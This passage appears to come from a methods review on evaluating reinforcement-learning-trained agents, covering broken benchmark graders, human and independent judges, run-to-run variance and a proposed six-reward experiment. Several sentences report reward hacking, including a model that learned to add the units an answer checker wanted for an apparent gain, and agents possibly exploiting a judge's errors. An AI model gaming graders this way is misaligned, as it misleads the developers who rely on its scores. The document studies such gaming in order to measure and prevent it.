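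Simple trial runs can reveal many faults. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task is solvable, and they also tested an agent that does nothing. The idle agent passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, because many requests are impossible and the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success. The two trained agents that *VICT* compares scored 40.0% and 45.1% on airline tasks. If *VICT* used a version of the benchmark with the same flaw, much of each score could come from tasks that require no action.

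Repairing a grader can change scores considerably. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, accepted one type of attack if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. This error raised scores by 32.5 points. On OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered UI-TARS's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Since the broken tasks are 28% of the total, the agent would gain that much from a repair only if it then solved all 13. Wan and colleagues note that OSWorld's developers have since fixed some of its checks, but checks that depend on live websites can break again.

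Researchers can run repaired tests on saved software patches without retraining the agents. For desktop tasks, they would need the saved final state of each virtual machine. Whoever repairs the tests shouldn't know which agent produced which attempt, because they might fix only the errors that hurt one agent and create a new bias.

### Using people or an independent grader

People can recognize valid solutions that a rule's author didn't foresee, but they also miss failures. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 attempts at web tasks, first on their own and then after seeing the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, a judge the team built. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The judge's explanations identified real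 mistakes, but their confidence may have swayed some annotators, so annotators should record their own judgments before seeing the judge's.

When a study compares rewards, the annotators also shouldn't know which reward was used to train each agent. Hiding the agents' own claims of success from the annotators would help too, because claims that persuade a judge may also persuade people.

The main drawback of human labeling is the time it takes. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labeling the 1,019 attempts in OSReward, or about 47 minutes per attempt. Three people judged each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. If each of the four agents trained on the rules or SeekJudge attempted Wan and colleagues' 58 test tasks once, labeling those 232 attempts with the same procedure would take about 180 hours.

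Using a third grader that neither agent trained on costs less. One such grader, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots from the attempt for each criterion. On two sets of human-labeled attempts, it accepted 1% and 8% of failures but rejected about 31% of successes. The table compares its verdicts on two agents with those of each benchmark's usual judge. WebTailBench is another benchmark of web tasks.

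| Benchmark | Grader | Fara-7B | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Usual judge | 74.6% | 90.6% | 16.0 |
| WebVoyager | Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 71.0% | 33.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Usual judge | 32.2% | 62.0% | 29.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Universal Verifier | 15.8% | 48.6% | 32.8 |
| WebTailBench | Usual judge | 39.6% | 62.5% | 22.9 |
| WebTailBench | Universal Verifier | 23.2% | 39.9% | 16.7 |

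GPT-5 leads whichever grader is used, but changing the grader doubles its lead on WebVoyager and cuts it by about a quarter on WebTailBench. The gaps between agents trained with programmatic rewards and those trained with judged rewards have mostly been far smaller than GPT-5's leads, so a different grader could easily change which agent scores higher.

The third grader should also make different mistakes from the training judge, unlike the second judge in Liu and colleagues' chat experiment. This is more likely if it examines different evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the machine's state after the agent finishes. But the paper's tests in live environments treat the benchmarks' official checks as correct, so they can't show whether the verifier is more accurate than those checks.

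Researchers can also combine graders. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies Zhu and colleagues' checklist to agents that try to improve scientific models. One separate agent computes each score on held-out data with the standard evaluation code, and a second looks for attempts to manipulate the evaluation. The researchers checked the second agent's findings against human judgment.

Reporting results under both graders for agents trained with rules and agents trained with judges would fill in all four cells of the table at the start of this section. If the graders rank the agents differently, people can review the attempts on which the graders disagree, as in Wan and colleagues' re-check. They should also review a random sample of the attempts on which the graders agree, because otherwise they would miss any errors the graders share.

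## Chance variation and the design of a cleaner experiment

Even with a perfect grader, two agents trained on the same reward would score differently by chance. A training run depends on randomly sampled attempts, so repeating it produces a different agent. A different set of test tasks might favor the other agent. Scores also rise and fall during training, so the result depends on which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the researchers report. Chance matters a great deal in these comparisons because most of the gaps between agents trained with judged rewards and those trained with programmatic rewards are only a few points.

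### One test of each agent

The same agent can get different scores on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, changing nothing between runs. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. Making the model always choose its most probable token didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change a token. In two attempts at one Django issue, the agent produced the same first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one attempt and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

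Shum and colleagues gave each of their agents one attempt per task. The hybrid-trained agent's 54.8% is 274 of 500 tasks, and the tests-only agent's 51.8% is 259. The reliability of this 15-task lead depends on how many tasks only one of the two agents solved. If b is the number that only the hybrid agent solved and c the number that only the tests-only agent solved, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) is

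$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

where N is 500 and b − c is 15. The paper doesn't give b and c, so the table tries three possible totals.

| Tasks solved by only one agent (b + c) | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 points | 2.1 |
| 75 | 1.7 points | 1.7 |
| 125 | 2.2 points | 1.3 |

The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the ratio exceeds 1.96, which requires b + c to be below about 60. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many pairs of models, the standard error of a gap is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate. Here that gives 2.2 points, as in the last row, which suggests that b + c is above 60. Two agents trained from the same starting model may agree more often than most pairs, so 75 is a reasonable guess for b + c, but the lead would still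 not be significant.

This calculation accounts for chance in the attempts and in the selection of tasks, but not for variation between training runs. Shum and colleagues report no repeated reinforcement learning runs. The "5 random runs" in their paper refer to picking the best of several attempts. If each agent's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error in the middle row would rise from 1.7 to 2.2 points.

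### Repeated training runs

From three pairs of repeated training runs, Wan and colleagues estimate that an agent's average test score has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Both scores in a comparison vary, so the standard error of one gap is 2.0 × √2 = 2.8 points. Averaging six gaps, from two agents and three task groups, reduces it to 2.8/√6 = 1.15 points. SeekJudge's average lead over OSWorld's rules was 3.3 points, or 2.9 standard errors.

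The standard deviation of 2.0 points is a rough estimate from only three pairs of runs, which makes that ratio less convincing. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 7.5 points. With so few repeats, a lead has to exceed 3.2 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level, and SeekJudge's lead has a p-value of about 0.06. The true deviation may also differ between settings, and the paper doesn't specify which runs were repeated.

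The estimate also leaves out chance in the choice of the 12 to 23 test tasks per group. The six gaps, which range from −2.5 to 8.4 points, give a rough check. Their standard deviation is 3.8 points, compared with the 2.8 expected from variation in training alone. The extra spread may come partly from the tasks and partly from real differences between the settings. With the observed standard deviation, the standard error of the average gap is 1.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for SeekJudge's lead runs from −0.7 to 7.3 points. Even this interval may be too narrow, because both agents faced the same tasks.

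The data therefore favor SeekJudge, but the rules could be equally good. SeekJudge is unlikely to be much worse than the rules, which matters more to a developer who has no rules to use.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) computes its confidence intervals by resampling the test problems, which leaves out variation between training runs. To account for this, it adds the difference between two runs of its control, and it makes no claim that depends on a difference smaller than about 3 points.

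### Choosing a checkpoint

Reporting an agent's best checkpoint inflates its score. Suppose an agent has stopped improving and each checkpoint's score has a chance error of 1.5 points. The best of five checkpoints will score 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of ten 2.3 points too high. When two agents are compared, the inflation roughly cancels if their scores are equally noisy and they have the same number of checkpoints. If one has ten checkpoints and the other five, the first agent's score is inflated by 0.6 points more on average.

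Wan and colleagues avoid this by averaging all five of their checkpoints. Fast learning raises this average, as does a high final score, so it could favor a judge that helps early and then levels off. Shum and colleagues don't describe a rule for choosing the checkpoints behind their main result. The choice matters because the ranking of the verifier-only and tests-only runs reversed during training.

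Averaging checkpoints can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint from each run and 3.5 after averaging five consecutive checkpoints. But a precisely measured gap can still come from chance in training. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed, which fixes the random choices in a run, and on one benchmark found more significant differences than chance in testing would produce.

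### How many runs and tasks

If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap, the number of matched pairs of runs needed to detect the gap 80% of the time is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A matched pair is two otherwise identical runs, one with each reward. For σ = 2 and a gap of Δ = 3 points, researchers need 7.84 × 8/9, or about seven pairs. They need about nine if they also have to estimate σ from these runs. For a gap of 1.5 points, the size of SeekJudge's lead with Qwen, they would need 28.

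These numbers depend heavily on σ, which varies widely between studies. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code-writing models with reinforcement learning and found a σ of at most 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained small search agents with five seeds and found an average σ of 0.8 points, with more variation on small test sets. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed in supervised fine-tuning affected results more than any change it tested to the data or method. It estimates that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs per condition.

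| Source of the estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Pairs needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B code models | 0.5 points | 1 |
| *SD-Search*, 3B search agents | 0.8 points | 2 |
| Wan and colleagues, desktop agents | 2.0 points | 7 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 35B model, fine-tuning only | About 4.4 points | 34 |

One pair is not enough to estimate the deviation, so the first row assumes that earlier runs have measured it. When runs vary little, a few pairs can be enough. *PolicyLong* (2026), which compares two ways of preparing long training texts, used three pairs and found a gain of 1.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 2.14.

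The search-agent comparison by Zhao and colleagues averages four evaluations of each agent, which reduces chance variation from testing but not from training. If their training runs varied as much as those in *SD-Search*, the difference between two agents' scores would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Search-R1's 0.4-point lead over IGPO with Qwen3-8B could then easily be due to chance, but its 15.8-point lead with the base model would be far too large for chance to explain.

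Extra training runs can't make up for having too few tasks. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap from one task to another, and T the number of test tasks. The standard error of the gap is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{T}}$$

Suppose τ is 10 points. With seven pairs and 23 tasks, the standard error is 2.3 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 2.1. With 13 pairs and 200 tasks, it falls to 1.1 points, low enough to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time. Small test sets can also produce misleading rankings. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed and successful training runs, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

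### Six rewards for the same agent

A cleaner experiment would train the same agent with six rewards:

- **Rule:** the benchmark's own check, which gives 0 or 1.
- **Binary judge:** a judge's verdict, also 0 or 1.
- **Graded judge:** the same judge's score between 0 and 1.
- **Hybrid:** the rule's result plus the judge's graded score.
- **Random reward:** the judge's graded scores, shuffled among the attempts at each task.
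- **Corrupted rule:** the rule's result, flipped at random as often as the binary judge disagrees with it.

Each comparison between two of them answers a separate question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Rule and binary judge | The effect of replacing the rule, with the scale unchanged |
| Binary judge and graded judge | The effect of a finer scale |
| Rule and hybrid | What the judge adds to a working check |
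| Graded judge and random reward | Whether the agent learns from the judge's assessments or would improve anyway |
| Rule and corrupted rule | The cost of random errors at the judge's rate |
| Corrupted rule and binary judge | The effect of which attempts the judge gets wrong |

The corrupted rule separates the number of a judge's errors from their pattern. On labeled trajectories, SeekJudge accepted 85% of successes and 14% of failures. To match those error rates, a program would run OSWorld's rule, then change 15% of the successes to failures and 14% of the failures to successes at random. Unlike a real judge's errors, these changes wouldn't depend on anything the agent does, so the agent couldn't learn to cause them.

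If the agents trained on the corrupted rule and on the binary judge do equally well, the judge's error rates are enough to explain its results. If the agent trained on the judge does worse, that would suggest the judge's errors are systematic in a harmful way, for example because the agent has learned to exploit them. That agent could also do better, because the judge's false positives might be attempts that came close, which are more useful to reinforce than random failures. Some of the judge's apparent errors might also be mistakes in the original rule, so people should check a sample of the disagreements.

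The error rates should match for each task as well as on average. A judge that misunderstands one task may accept all eight failed attempts, and the policy then gets no update. Random flips at a rate of 14% would cause at least one of the eight to be accepted about 70% of the time, which would produce an update. Matching each task's rates would keep this difference from affecting the comparison.

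Error rates also change during training, as they did when the Qwen agents trained on CUAJudge. The researchers could therefore score every attempt in the judge's run with the rule as well, measure the error rates every 15 steps, and apply them to the same steps of the corrupted-rule run. The corrupted rule would then become more lenient when the judge does, but the agent still couldn't control which failures pass.

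### Settings to fix before training

Each reward should get the same number of trial runs for tuning, because a learning rate that suits a pass-or-fail reward may be wrong for a graded one. These runs should use tasks separate from the test tasks, so that no reward is tuned to the test results. Wan and colleagues set the weight of SeekJudge's step values once and tried no others, so they didn't tune that part of the reward to the test results.

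A pilot can then show how many runs the main experiment needs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with about ten seeds, measuring how much the paired differences vary, and using that to calculate the number of runs. Pilot runs should be as long as the real ones. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a judge-based reward had no visible effect at a twelfth of the control's scale. At full scale, the model learned to add the units that the answer checker required, which produced a large apparent gain without any real improvement.

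The researchers should write down the seeds, the main comparison and the checkpoint rule before training begins. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simple grid worlds, did this for two model designs, training both on the same 30 seeds. For the reward experiment, the main result could be the average of the last three checkpoints, with learning speed as a separate measure. Naming one main comparison matters because six independent comparisons at the 5% level carry up to a 26% chance of at least one false finding. Correcting for all six would raise the number of pairs needed from seven to 11.

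The test should include applications that appear in neither the agent's training nor the judge's. For example, an agent could train on Chrome and Impress and be tested on a spreadsheet and a mail program. Wan and colleagues used new tasks in the same application, which can't show whether what an agent learns from a reward carries over to unfamiliar software. People who don't know which reward each agent was trained with should score the final attempts, since both the rules and the judge could favor the agents trained on them.

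Each training run by Wan and colleagues took about a day on eight A100 GPUs, so running six rewards seven times each would take about 42 days on the same hardware, for one agent and one group of tasks. A team with only half that computing time should run the rule, the binary judge and the corrupted rule seven times each, instead of running all six rewards three or four times.
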